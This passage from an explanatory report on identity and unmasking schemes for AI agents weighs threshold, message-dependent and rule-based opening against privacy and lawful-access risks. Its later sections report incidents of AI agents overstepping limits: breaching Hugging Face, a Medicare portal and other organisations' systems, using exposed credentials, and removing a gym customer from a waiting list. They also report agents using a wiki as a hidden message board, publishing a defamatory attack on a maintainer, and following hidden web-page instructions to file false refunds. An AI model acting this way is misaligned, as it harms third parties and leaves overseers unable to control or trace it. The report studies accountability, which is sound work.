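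| Two relays with different operators | The same | More delay | Neither operator sees both ends unless they cooperate |
| Batching requests | Timing | Waiting | Whoever runs the batch |
| A shared agent platform | Her network address and unusual software | Dependence on one company | The platform sees every task in full |
| Less disclosure | Attributes and the content of tasks | Sometimes worse service | Each service, but it learns less |

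Relays help prevent linking only if an agent changes all its identifiers at the same time. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) recommends that a car change its network identifiers whenever it changes its pseudonym, because an unchanged address would link the old and new pseudonyms. Similarly, an agent that uses a new credential but keeps its connection or cookies open can still be linked to its old credential.

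Batching protects an agent only if enough other agents use the relay at around the same time. The same paper points out that if only one car changes its pseudonym in an unobserved area, anyone watching both ends can trivially follow it. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) likewise stresses that protection depends on how many vehicles are nearby and how often they arrive. If one agent a minute reaches a relay, a batch of 100 takes over an hour and a half to fill, and the average request waits about 50 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a job application, but not for buying concert tickets.

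Random delays disguise timing with less overhead, but they may not work for long. In *Known By Their Actions*, a classifier that relied mainly on timing switched to other clues, such as where the agent clicked, after training on delayed traffic. Jeong and colleagues tried adding decoy questions and avoiding distinctive websites, which made their attack 29% less effective on average with little loss in the quality of the agent's work, so most of the leak remained.

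A shared platform is probably the most convenient defence against services linking a user's tasks. Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents were almost impossible to tell apart by their network traffic, and a platform's customers would look even more alike. But a thief or someone with a court order could then get all of Alice's tasks from one place.

Disclosing less is the only one of these defences that doesn't give anyone a new view of Alice's tasks. In Flanagan's travel example, the agent could ask for a refundable aisle seat without mentioning the medical condition, but an airline that doesn't know about the condition can't offer special help. When buying the gift, the agent could use a pick-up point instead of Alice's home address and a prepaid card instead of her own.

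These defences also do little against services that share records if the agent shows each of them the same identifier, as in the system He and colleagues describe.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Palakodety argues that AI makes it possible to link a person's permanent identifiers even to those they use in only one place. Per-task identities may still be worth the trouble, because a data broker wants to profile millions of people cheaply, and a link that takes work to establish is much less useful for that than an identifier.

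With a stable identifier, linking a million customers takes one database query. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their web-searching agent investigated, so a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million, and the results would include mistakes. The price will fall as models get cheaper, but it is unlikely to fall to the price of a database query soon.

False links are a particular problem when true links are rare. Suppose 100 of the gift shop's 10,000 customers are also patients at the clinic. A broker's method finds half of them and wrongly links only 1% of the other customers. It produces 50 correct links and 99 false ones, so about two-thirds of the people it lists as patients are not patients. These errors make the list less valuable, but they also harm the 99 people wrongly listed.

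A broker can reduce the errors by reporting only its most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues simulated a case where only one account in 10,000 had a true match. Their method could still find 9% of the true matches, with 90% of the matches it reported being correct. Per-task identities would then protect most people from bulk profiling, but not those whose tasks are the most distinctive.

Alice is much less protected against someone with a particular interest in her. An employer who wants to know about one applicant can easily afford $4 and can have a person check the result. Lermen and colleagues emphasise that language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the cost.

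### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how often real agents using per-task credentials can be linked across tasks, which would settle the matter. Even the account-matching experiments link people who wrote far more under one name than a per-task identity would allow.

Researchers could recruit several thousand volunteers whose agents book appointments, apply for jobs and buy gifts for a month, using a new credential for each task. They would give an attacker the logs of two services, then of all the services, and finally of a relay or an agent platform as well. They would measure the share of true links the attacker finds while keeping 99% of its reported links correct. Some volunteers should use only one service, to show how often the attacker links strangers. The study would have to be fairly large, because even an attacker that made no mistakes would need to report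 about 300 links before researchers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%.

The researchers should then repeat the attack, removing one channel at a time. If the linkage rate fell almost to chance once agents stopped reusing email addresses and payment cards, fairly simple changes to agent software would make per-task identities work. If the rate stayed high because of what the tasks reveal, better credentials would not help much.

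## Whether the power to unmask can be kept in bounds

Even if no service can link Alice's tasks, the key that reveals who filed a false refund claim can also reveal who visited the clinic. Supporters of openers rely on courts, procedures and cryptography to limit the key's use to cases that justify it. People have argued for decades about whether such limits hold, mostly in debates about the related power of governments to access encrypted communications.

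### The objection to holding a key

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which it would keep a key that police could use with legal authorisation. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) described the risks of such schemes, most of which apply to any opener.

A central keyholder would give thieves one place to attack instead of millions. An employee might misuse the key out of greed, conviction, or fear of blackmail. Impostors might send false requests, and a keyholder that had to answer any of 17,000 US law enforcement agencies within two hours, day or night, would have little time to check them. Someone who stole one officer's signing key could use it to forge requests for many other keys.

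Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. The government wanted access without the user's knowledge, and Abelson and colleagues pointed out that this prevents the person with the most reason to watch for abuse from doing so.

Authorities might also lawfully use the key for more and more purposes. He et al. warn that tracing meant for serious crime may spread to minor infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. A scheme for agents would already cover civil disputes on its first day, because its tribunal opens refund claims.

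The US government gave up on key escrow in 2000. When the FBI and the British prime minister again called for access to encrypted data, many of the same experts responded with *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that such "exceptional access" had become more dangerous because far more of society now depended on encryption. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but the experts argued that this is impractical because police want data quickly.

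### What has happened to lawful-access systems

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access interface of a telephone switch at Vodafone Greece. This is the most relevant case that Abelson and colleagues cite, because the intruders used a feature built for the police. The weakness was probably not unusual, since the US National Security Agency found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch that manufacturers submitted to it for testing.

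Other intruders have gone after records of who is under surveillance. Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people US investigators had noticed. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the networks of several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. The theft doesn't prove that the hackers got in through a wiretap system or that such systems were their main target. According to SecurityWeek, officials later thought the hackers had wanted deep access to the networks more generally.

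The police have also lost data of their own. In September 2026, thieves published or held data on FBI employees that showed who worked on electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, 2026). Two months later, the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database (Associated Press, *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*, 2026). Neither case involved a lawful-access system, but a blackmailer could use a list of surveillance staff to choose targets. Abelson and colleagues raised the same concern in 2015 after a theft of US government personnel records.

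These incidents show that well-funded institutions can lose control of such systems, but how often this happens is unknown because nobody has published a count of the systems that stayed secure.

### How much of the objection applies to agents

An opener for agents would mostly compare well with police access to messages. It would reveal a name rather than the content of a conversation. It also wouldn't need the agent's signing key, so a thief who stole the opening key could unmask Alice but not sign as her agent.

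Unmasking is also less urgent. A refund dispute can wait a week, so several institutions could each hold part of the key offline and examine each request properly. An agent that is still causing harm needs stopping at once, but a service can block its credential without learning whose it is.

A civil case doesn't need secrecy either, because the shop cannot sue Alice without telling her. The rules could therefore require the opener to notify her of every civil opening. She could then challenge a mistaken opening, and she would notice if no lawsuit followed. Criminal investigators would still want secrecy, at least for a while.

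One technical objection from 2015 applies almost unchanged. Modern messaging systems use a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, so someone who later steals a key can't read earlier conversations. An opener must keep its key for as long as a dispute might arise, and a thief could use it on every record from that period. The opener could limit the damage by switching to a new key each month and destroying each old one when the time limit for claims on its records expires. With a one-year limit, a theft would expose about a year of records rather than all of them.

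He and colleagues defend the Chinese system, in which two agencies each hold half of the record, against the objections in the exceptional-access papers. They say that splitting the record resolves the concern about a single target, only partly resolves the concern about complexity, and does not address the precedent that a tracing system sets. They are right that a thief gains little by stealing from one agency. But the authority that orders a trace receives both halves, and its case files would list agents alongside their principals' names. Lists of people under investigation attract spies, as the thefts from Google and the telephone companies show. Splitting the record does not protect such a list, though deleting closed cases would keep it short.

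### Splitting the opening key

*Threshold opening* divides the unmasking key among several holders, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. It is meant to stop a lone insider, or a thief who breaks into one institution, from using the key.

Suppose a consumer tribunal, a court and a privacy organisation hold the shares, and any two of them can open a claim. The opening key is v = 3. Whoever sets up the system draws a random line that starts at 3, such as 3 + 2t, and gives the holders its values at t = 1, 2 and 3:

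| Holder | t | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | 1 | 5 |
| Court | 2 | 7 |
| Privacy organisation | 3 | 9 |

Two points determine a line, so the tribunal and the court could work out the key as 2 · 5 − 7 = 3, and the court and the privacy organisation could work it out as 3 · 7 − 2 · 9 = 3. The tribunal alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that fits its 5. For example, the line 1 + 4t also fits, and would make the key 1.

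The holders never have to put the key together. In the verifiable encryption described earlier, the agent picks a random r and sends C₁ = gʳ and C₂ = Vʳ · gⁿ, where V = gᵛ and n stands for Alice's name. Let g = 2, r = 4 and n = 2, and keep only the remainder after division by 23. Then C₁ = 16 and C₂ = 8, and opening works as follows:

1. The tribunal raises C₁ to the power of its share and gets 16⁵, which leaves 6.
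2. The court does the same and gets 16⁷, which leaves 18.
3. Anyone can combine the two answers in the same way as the shares, with multiplication in place of addition: 6² / 18 = 2. This is the mask, C₁ᵛ.
4. Dividing it out gives C₂ / 2 = 4, which is 2², so the register entry for n = 2 identifies Alice.

The answers 6 and 18 work only for this claim, so the tribunal cannot use them to open the clinic visit and has to ask the court again for every new case. This addresses part of a 1997 warning that a whole key reassembled for the police would become a target.

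A dishonest holder could send a wrong answer to sabotage an investigation or point it at someone else. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* prevents this by letting anyone check each holder's answer, without the computationally demanding proofs that earlier designs required from holders. The holders don't need to exchange messages with each other. In the basic version, all of them must take part, and signers stay anonymous as long as at least one holder is honest. The encrypted part takes 160 bytes.

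How many holders to require is a choice between two risks. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of leaking its share during the key's lifetime and, separately, a 10% chance of losing it or going out of service:

| Who must take part | Chance that thieves can open claims | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

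Requiring two of three reduces both risks. Requiring all three, as the forensic trail does, gives the best protection against theft but lets any one holder block a justified opening as well as an abusive one. The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, so three offices that used the same software supplier would do worse than it predicts.

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key in half at least doubles the cost of holding it, not counting the cost of coordination.

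### Approving one message at a time

With threshold opening, the holders have to cooperate again for every signature, which is slow when an investigator needs to open many signatures on the same message. *Message-dependent opening*, which Sakai and other cryptographers proposed, instead gives an *admitter* the power to approve a particular message. Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, give the example of passengers who prove they have a metro pass by anonymously signing the date and time. After a crime, the admitter could approve the time it happened. The opener could then identify everyone who signed at that time, but nobody who travelled an hour later.

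The agent encrypts its identity in two layers. The inner layer is made with the text of the message, so only a key derived from exactly that text can remove it. The outer layer is made with the opener's public key. The opener can remove only the outer layer, and the admitter can compute the key only for the inner one, so identifying the agent takes both of them. An opener that wanted to browse clinic visits would have to ask the admitter to approve each message from those visits.

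The scope of an approval therefore depends on what agents sign. If Alice's agent signs "refund of $30 for order 8841", approving that text opens one claim. If the shop has all agents sign "refund claim, week 32", one approval opens every claim from that week, including honest ones. A service that wanted to learn more about its customers could choose vague wording, so agents would need a rule against signing it.

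Libert and Joye's signatures take up 68 kilobytes in a group of a million members, about 350 times as much as the 2004 group signature. Part of the difference comes from a higher security level and from a proof that does not treat a hash function as perfectly random. An agent that signed 3,000 calls a day would send 204 megabytes of signatures daily. An earlier version's signatures were half the size, but it protected members only if the admitter approved no more than a fixed number of messages. Either version might be practical for signing a job application, but hardly for signing every request an agent makes.

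The admitter and the opener can still open any signature if they cooperate. They could also combine this method with traceable signatures to identify everyone who signed a suspicious message and then find everything else those people signed. Libert and Joye present this as a useful feature, but it would be a serious loss of privacy for anyone who was on the metro at the time.

### A rule the signer knows in advance

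All these openers can unmask any signature if enough officials agree. *Bifurcated signatures* leave some signatures with nothing to unmask. Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Bifurcated Signatures*, let a rule decide, at the moment of signing, whether a signature is traceable. The rule is a formula P that depends on the message M, the signer's identity id and possibly some secret information w, such as a hidden price. It gives 1 if the signer may stay anonymous and 0 if not. The signer encrypts

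(1 − P) · id

to the tracing authority, and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the rule.

Suppose purchases of $1,000 or more are traceable. When Alice's agent buys a $40 gift, P is 1 and the agent encrypts (1 − 1) · id = 0. When it buys a $1,200 computer, P is 0 and the agent encrypts her identity, id. The two ciphertexts look alike to everyone except the authority. If a thief stole the authority's key, or a quantum computer broke the encryption, the ciphertext from the gift purchase would still reveal only a zero.

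Alice can therefore know before she acts whether anyone will be able to trace her. Libert and colleagues contrast this with *accountable tracing signatures*, in which the authority decides, as each member joins, whether that member will always be traceable, and never tells them.

The scheme also hides from outsiders which purchases are traceable. This helps when only the payer and payee know the amount, since an observer could otherwise count the large payments. The refund shop can still tell which purchases are traceable, because it can see the price and read the rule.

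A fixed threshold is easy to evade. A $1,000 rule would leave all forty of Alice's $30 claims anonymous, although they total $1,200. People have long split up payments to stay below reporting limits, and an agent can do it without effort. The rule would need to cover totals, such as the sum of each pseudonym's claims for the week.

Libert and colleagues describe their quantum-resistant version as only a first feasibility result and leave a practical one as an open problem. A more efficient version uses pairings, as the 2004 group signature does. In both versions, signature length depends on how many steps of the rule must run in sequence, not on the rule's total size, so a long list of simple conditions need not make signatures longer.

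### Opening after enough reports

Blazy and Mallordy (2025) propose a scheme for anonymous social networks that keeps a user anonymous until an authority has validated a set number of abuse reports. They divide the power to unmask users, and they prove that the scheme is secure even against dishonest authorities. They also describe a version designed to resist quantum computers.

Such a scheme has to recognise that several reports concern the same person without letting anyone link that person's other activity. Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp (2025), in *k-Anonymous Group Signatures*, show how hard this is. In earlier designs the signer either had to remember its previous signatures or left investigators with an enormous search. Leaving out constant factors, this is how the search grows with n signatures and a threshold of k reports, with figures for the shop's 500 claims and a threshold of three:

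| Design | Work to find an offender | With n = 500 and k = 3 | Signatures unlinkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier designs in which signers keep no record | nᵏ | 125,000,000 | Depends on the design |
| Banerjee and colleagues' fast scheme | n + k | 503 | No |
| Their unlinkable scheme | n² · k | 750,000 | Yes |

Signing without a record suits agents because copies of an agent could work at the same time without sharing a counter. But the fast scheme lacks unlinkability, which is the purpose of a per-task identity. The unlinkable scheme, which Banerjee and colleagues call a proof of concept, is practical for 500 claims, but with a million claims the search would take about three trillion steps. It is an open question whether one scheme can combine signing without a record, fast tracing and unlinkability.

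A fixed threshold of reports is also unfair to busy agents. Suppose the authority wrongly upholds 5% of reports against honest claims, and three upheld reports unmask a principal. Someone with ten honest claims reported has about a 1% chance of being unmasked, while a company whose agents have had 100 reported has an 88% chance. The threshold should therefore depend on how much an agent does or on how recent the reports are. But any threshold above one would fail to help the hospital whose patient records an agent published in a single act.

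### Finding only the people on a list

*Privacy-Preserving Blueprints* (2023) suits authorities that already know whom they are looking for. It lets an auditor publish an encoded version of a secret watchlist. When Alice's agent shows a credential, the agent uses this encoding to produce a sealed record of her identity, and anyone can check that the record matches the credential. If her name is on the list, the auditor can recover her identity from the record. If not, the auditor learns nothing more about her.

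This could stop a bank's regulator from collecting every customer's name to find a few under sanctions. It would not help the refund shop, because nobody has a reason to list Alice before the fraud, and afterwards nobody knows which name to add.

Keeping the list secret helps investigators, but it also prevents the public from checking who is on it. A list with every citizen's name would give the auditor the same power as an ordinary opener, who can unmask anyone. A court or an independent inspector would have to approve each list and any changes to it.

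The method can in principle check more than whether a name is on a list, but *Privacy-Preserving Blueprints* says the general version is too inefficient for practical use. The watchlist version is much more efficient and rests on a standard cryptographic assumption, but a large quantum computer would break that assumption.

### What designers could use now

Most of these limits exist as designs with security proofs, and no public identity system appears to use message-dependent, rule-based or report-based opening.

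| Limit | Abuse it prevents | How far the work has come | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold opening | One insider or thief opening claims alone | Prototype, in the forensic trail | 13 to 16% more computing for the user |
| Message-dependent opening | Browsing through unrelated messages | Design with proof | 68 KB per signature |
| Bifurcated signatures | Tracing acts that the rule left anonymous | Design with proof | Grows with the depth of the rule |
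| Opening after reports | Unmasking someone over a single complaint | Design with proof | A search that grows with the square of the number of signatures, if they are unlinkable |
| Blueprints | Collecting names that are not on a list | Design with proof, for watchlists | Too high for other uses |

Threshold opening is the obvious choice for refund claims because it is the simplest option and a version already exists for identity credentials. The others need more complex proofs, and complexity adds risk. Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that researchers had found weaknesses in most key-escrow proposals, including the National Security Agency's, after they were first implemented.

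### One government, a wider rule and a false report

Cryptography can require three signatures on an order, but it cannot make the signers independent. If one ministry appoints and pays all three, or one law compels them, the same pressure can make them all sign an improper order. He et al. make this point about threshold schemes in general, where the state would probably still appoint the key holders in practice. Holders in different countries would be harder to compel together, but each country could then block the others' investigations.

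Legislators can also change what counts as a good reason to unmask someone. How much this harms people who acted under the old rules depends on the design. If every purchase carries Alice's encrypted name, a new law can also apply to last year's purchases. With bifurcated signatures, lowering the limit from $1,000 to $100 affects only later purchases, because the earlier small ones contain no name. This is a substantial advantage over the other designs, though deleting old opening keys gives some of the same protection much more easily. Neither protects future purchases, since the authorities can require agents to use the new rule.

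False evidence can mislead any opener. The shop could claim that an item never left the warehouse when it did, and all three holders might approve the opening in good faith. A signature proves what Alice's agent claimed, but it doesn't prove that the claim was false. Holders would need evidence from someone other than the shop, such as the delivery company, and false complaints would need to carry a penalty. Requiring several reports helps only if they come from independent sources, because a dishonest shop could write them all itself.

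### Choosing between the user, the state and a divided key

He and colleagues offer a way to decide which arrangement suits a country. They borrow the legal test of proportionality, under which a measure must have a proper purpose, be able to achieve it, intrude no more than necessary, and not cost more than it gains. They apply it to three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who controls disclosure | Main strength | Main weakness |
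|---|---|---|---|
| User control, as in the European wallet | The user, for each transaction | Resists an overreaching state | The user can refuse, so accountability is voluntary |
| State escrow, as in the Chinese system | Authorities, through legal process | Companies never hold the name | A state that compels both agencies can trace anyone |
| Cryptographic threshold | A minimum number of keyholders | An improper trace is infeasible without enough holders | Managing keys across a whole country, and holders who may be unavailable |

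For He and colleagues, the choice between escrow and user control depends mainly on whether the principal has more to fear from companies or from the state. They favour escrow if companies are the greater threat, because it keeps the principal's name from them, and user control if the state is. The choice can also change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agent's actions are and how well the courts constrain the authority that can trace people. If nobody can show that the courts constrain this authority in practice, He and colleagues advise "do not deploy escrow here", even where companies are a serious threat.

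This last condition is the most useful part of the framework because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system. He and colleagues decline to say whether China meets it, because that would require legal analysis beyond their expertise. The case for the system they built therefore remains unproven by their own test. They add that the question would have to be asked again if the law made binding compulsory.

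The framework's main question can lead to user control or escrow but never to a threshold arrangement, even though a threshold resists abuse better. He and colleagues argue that a split between agencies at least leaves two paper trails when the state compels both, whereas a purely cryptographic split might not. But keyholders in a cryptographic split can keep logs too. It seems better to treat the threshold as a stronger form of escrow and ask whether a country can support it.

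A country also probably doesn't need a single rule on unmasking. Alice may fear the gift shop's marketing department more than the police, but fear the police more when she uses a clinic that offers treatment her government disapproves of. Credentials that carry an encrypted identity would allow a different rule for each kind of service.

### Requests from other countries

Agents deal with foreign services all the time, so whose courts to trust is an international question. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues asked which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part in an international system of access, and who would decide. Nobody has settled this for agents and, according to He and colleagues, countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities.

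Identity escrow may be acceptable in a country whose courts constrain its authorities, but that country must not carry out tracing requests from a country without such courts unless the requests meet its own standards. One prediction is that the agent economy will therefore split along the boundary between these two kinds of country. The proposed test is the pattern of future recognition agreements.

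The view that X should refuse to hand over names is a recommendation, while the split is a forecast. X's government might hand over names anyway, in return for trade or help with its own investigations. That would refute the forecast but not the recommendation. The forecast is plausible, because a shop in Y that cannot get names from X may turn away agents from X or demand that they identify themselves openly.

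A court in X could reduce the split by acting on the foreign shop's claim without passing on Alice's name. It could examine the evidence, open the claim under its own rules, and forward the lawsuit to her. If she paid, the shop would get its $30 and Y's authorities would learn nothing about her. This would work for money claims but not for arrest requests, and for small sums the court's costs would exceed the claim.

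### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how openers will behave, which operators could measure. He and colleagues call for an independent oversight body with enforcement powers, regular reviews after which tracing powers lapse unless legislators renew them, and published statistics. They plan to publish a count of traces for their own system, but readers could learn little about openers' behavior from the count alone, since 1,000 openings could have unmasked 1,000 proven fraudsters or 1,000 journalists' sources.

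Operators would need to publish at least the following each year:

- the number of requests, refusals and openings, and how many people each opening identified
- the suspected offence or type of dispute in each case
- how many of the people identified later received notice, and how many successfully complained
- every known theft or leak of keys, shares or case files

The types of dispute would show whether the purpose is widening. If an opener set up for fraud spends a growing share of its time on unpaid parking fines, the critics were right about that opener. Refusals are harder to interpret. An opener that never refuses may be approving requests without checking them, or the police may have learned to send only well-founded ones. An overseer could tell the difference by sending it deliberately faulty requests, such as ones with an expired warrant or evidence about the wrong claim, and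 counting how many it approves. Staff who knew about the tests would also have a reason to read each request carefully.

Each keyholder should publish its own count of the unmaskings it has taken part in. In a scheme that requires all three keyholders, hiding an unmasking would then take three false reports, and a mismatch between the counts would give investigators a lead.

Ten years of good conduct would be strong evidence that an opener can stay within its limits under the governments of those years. It would be weaker evidence that the opener would do so under the next government, which could inherit the keys and every record they still open. To address that risk, an operator would have to show that it had destroyed its old keys on schedule.

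## Whether unmasking reaches whoever is responsible

Suppose the refund shop proves that a claim is false, the tribunal and the court approve the request to unmask the signer, and opening the signature correctly identifies Alice as the registered holder of the key. This establishes that someone signed the claim with her key, but not whether anyone else had it, what she had told her agent to do, or whether she could have prevented the fraud. He et al. themselves warn that the "definite" principal to whom a trace leads is not always the responsible one.

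### Stolen keys

Stealing an agent's key can be easy. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, about OpenClaw, a program people use to run their own AI agents. Many users had left its control page open to the internet. If they had also misconfigured it, any visitor could read every credential the agent used, including its signing keys, and then impersonate the owner in traffic that looked normal.

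Unmasking the thief's signatures would identify Alice, so she would need evidence of the theft, such as a record of a stranger logging in to her server or a claim signed while her agent was switched off. He et al. guard against hijacking while a principal registers an agent, but their design does not cover later theft of keys, as is usual in this field.

Even if key theft is rare, innocent people could make up a large share of the people an opener names. Suppose that in a year one principal in 1,000 commits refund fraud with their own key, and another one in 1,000 has a key stolen and used for refund fraud. Half of the principals identified would then be victims of theft. Better tracing would probably raise that share, because a fraudster who expects to be traced has more reason to use somebody else's key.

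Agents can also misuse other people's credentials even when no human has stolen them. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), it also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts at other services. Tracing those logins by the credentials alone would have led to the account holders, not OpenAI.

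### Lent credentials and hired principals

Alice might also willingly let somebody else use her credential. Mishra and colleagues call it a *proof proxy* attack when a holder presents their own credential on another user's behalf. Alice's device could answer the shop's challenge while the other user's agent does everything else, so the other user never needs her key. The shop would see an ordinary presentation.

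Opening it identifies Alice, which is the right result if the offence is selling proofs of age. If the buyer used her proof to file false refund claims, she is at most an accomplice, and the buyer has the money. Investigators would have to trace the buyer through payments or messages between the two, or through the account that received the refunds.

A *straw principal* registers agents in their own name for someone else to run. The straw may do it for money or under threat, or may be the victim of identity theft. He et al. write that every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts, citing studies from 2013 and 2016, and they assume their own system will too. Those markets developed for accounts meant for people. Agents could make a straw more profitable, because in the Chinese system a person passes the face check once and can then register any number of agents.

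Suppose a recruiter pays a student $100 to register 1,000 agents, and each agent files forty false claims of $30. The recruiter takes $1.2 million. A trace would work perfectly but lead to the student, who cannot repay the money. As He and colleagues concede, reaching the responsible party may then take a further step outside the identity system, such as finding out who paid the student or who controlled the agents' servers.

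Limits per principal would make straws less profitable. If the shop allowed each principal three claims a week, however many agents they had, the student's registration would bring in only $90 a week from that shop. But enforcing the limit would require linking all of a principal's agents, which could also help someone build a profile of that principal.

### When nobody ordered the harm

Even if Alice keeps her key safe and lends it to nobody, her agent can do something she didn't want. Suppose someone writes hidden instructions on a web page for agents to request refunds for past orders, and her agent follows them. Opening the signature proves that her agent made the requests. The person who wrote the instructions should be held responsible, but the signature contains no information about them.

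To show what happened, Alice would need her original instructions, a record of what the agent read, and the page as it was at the time. Her own copy of the page is weak evidence, because she could have written the hidden text herself. The site may have changed the page since, or may show the text only to agents. BAID uses a kind of proof to show where a model's replies came from, and this could in principle also show what a website sent. Investigators would then have to find out who could have edited the page, which might be the site's owner, an advertiser or anyone who had posted a comment.

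An agent can also cause harm without anyone misleading it. In August, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), discussed a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

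The user's name would do little to establish who was responsible in such a case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. In the gym example, the log could show whether the user had told the agent to get a place by any means. The documentation could show whether the developer knew that the agent took such shortcuts, and the information about tools could show whether anyone had intended the agent to be able to edit other customers' bookings.

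A principal's responsibility can depend as much on what it knew as on what its agent did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A signature could have identified OpenAI as the source of the later intrusion, but it could not have revealed that staff had received a warning.

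### What Anthropic's logs could and could not explain

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

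Anthropic itself traced the intrusions to its agents by searching 141,006 test runs, a search it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so they would have had no reason to ask for an opening. Anthropic also thought these agents were offline, so it is unlikely to have given them credentials to show to outside services. In one incident the model set up an account with a free email address and later used a security company's credentials. Tracing the account would probably have led nowhere, and tracing the credentials would have led to the company, which was one of the victims. None of the schemes described so far seems likely to have prevented these intrusions or revealed them sooner.

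In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

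This change could affect who should pay. If the open connection was the whole cause, Anthropic and Irregular might share the blame for a badly configured test. If the model was reckless, Anthropic bears more of the responsibility because it trained the model. A signature would have identified Anthropic in both cases, and the first explanation was wrong even though the logs were complete. METR, an independent evaluation group, is due to investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff, which a court could not do for a dispute over a $30 refund.

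### Harm that leaves no signature

An identity scheme cannot unmask whoever is responsible for an agent that never presents a credential. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

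Such names are weak evidence, because anyone can choose them. But according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers also rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after they published their report. An opener could have confirmed the source sooner only if the wiki had required a credential from every editor, including people. An anonymous limit on edits would probably have been more useful. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a very strict limit would have inconvenienced almost nobody.

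Attribution took longer after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicines, and it retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that investigators had so far found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

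Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the breach, after reviewing its old logs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
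| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

An identity scheme would probably have changed little. If the portal had required a signed proof with every request, the government would have had a record leading to OpenAI. But few designers would require identification from people reading public statistics, and an agent that gets around a portal's other controls might get around this requirement too. The government also didn't know about the breach, so it wouldn't have asked anyone to open a signature. Better monitoring at the portal or at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days, and a legal duty to report could have shortened the next 29.

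Knowing the company's name also did not settle who was legally responsible. Coker reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Identification would have mattered more to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib. In February he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the article defamatory and complains of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the agent. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

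On 12 February, Willison (2026) noted clues in the agent's public profile that it ran on OpenClaw, but these did not identify the agent's owner. With a reader's help, Shambaugh analysed the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the article eight hours in. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove control of the agent by posting a unique key on one of its accounts.

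The operator did come forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. They called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh gave his own odds for what had happened:

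| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
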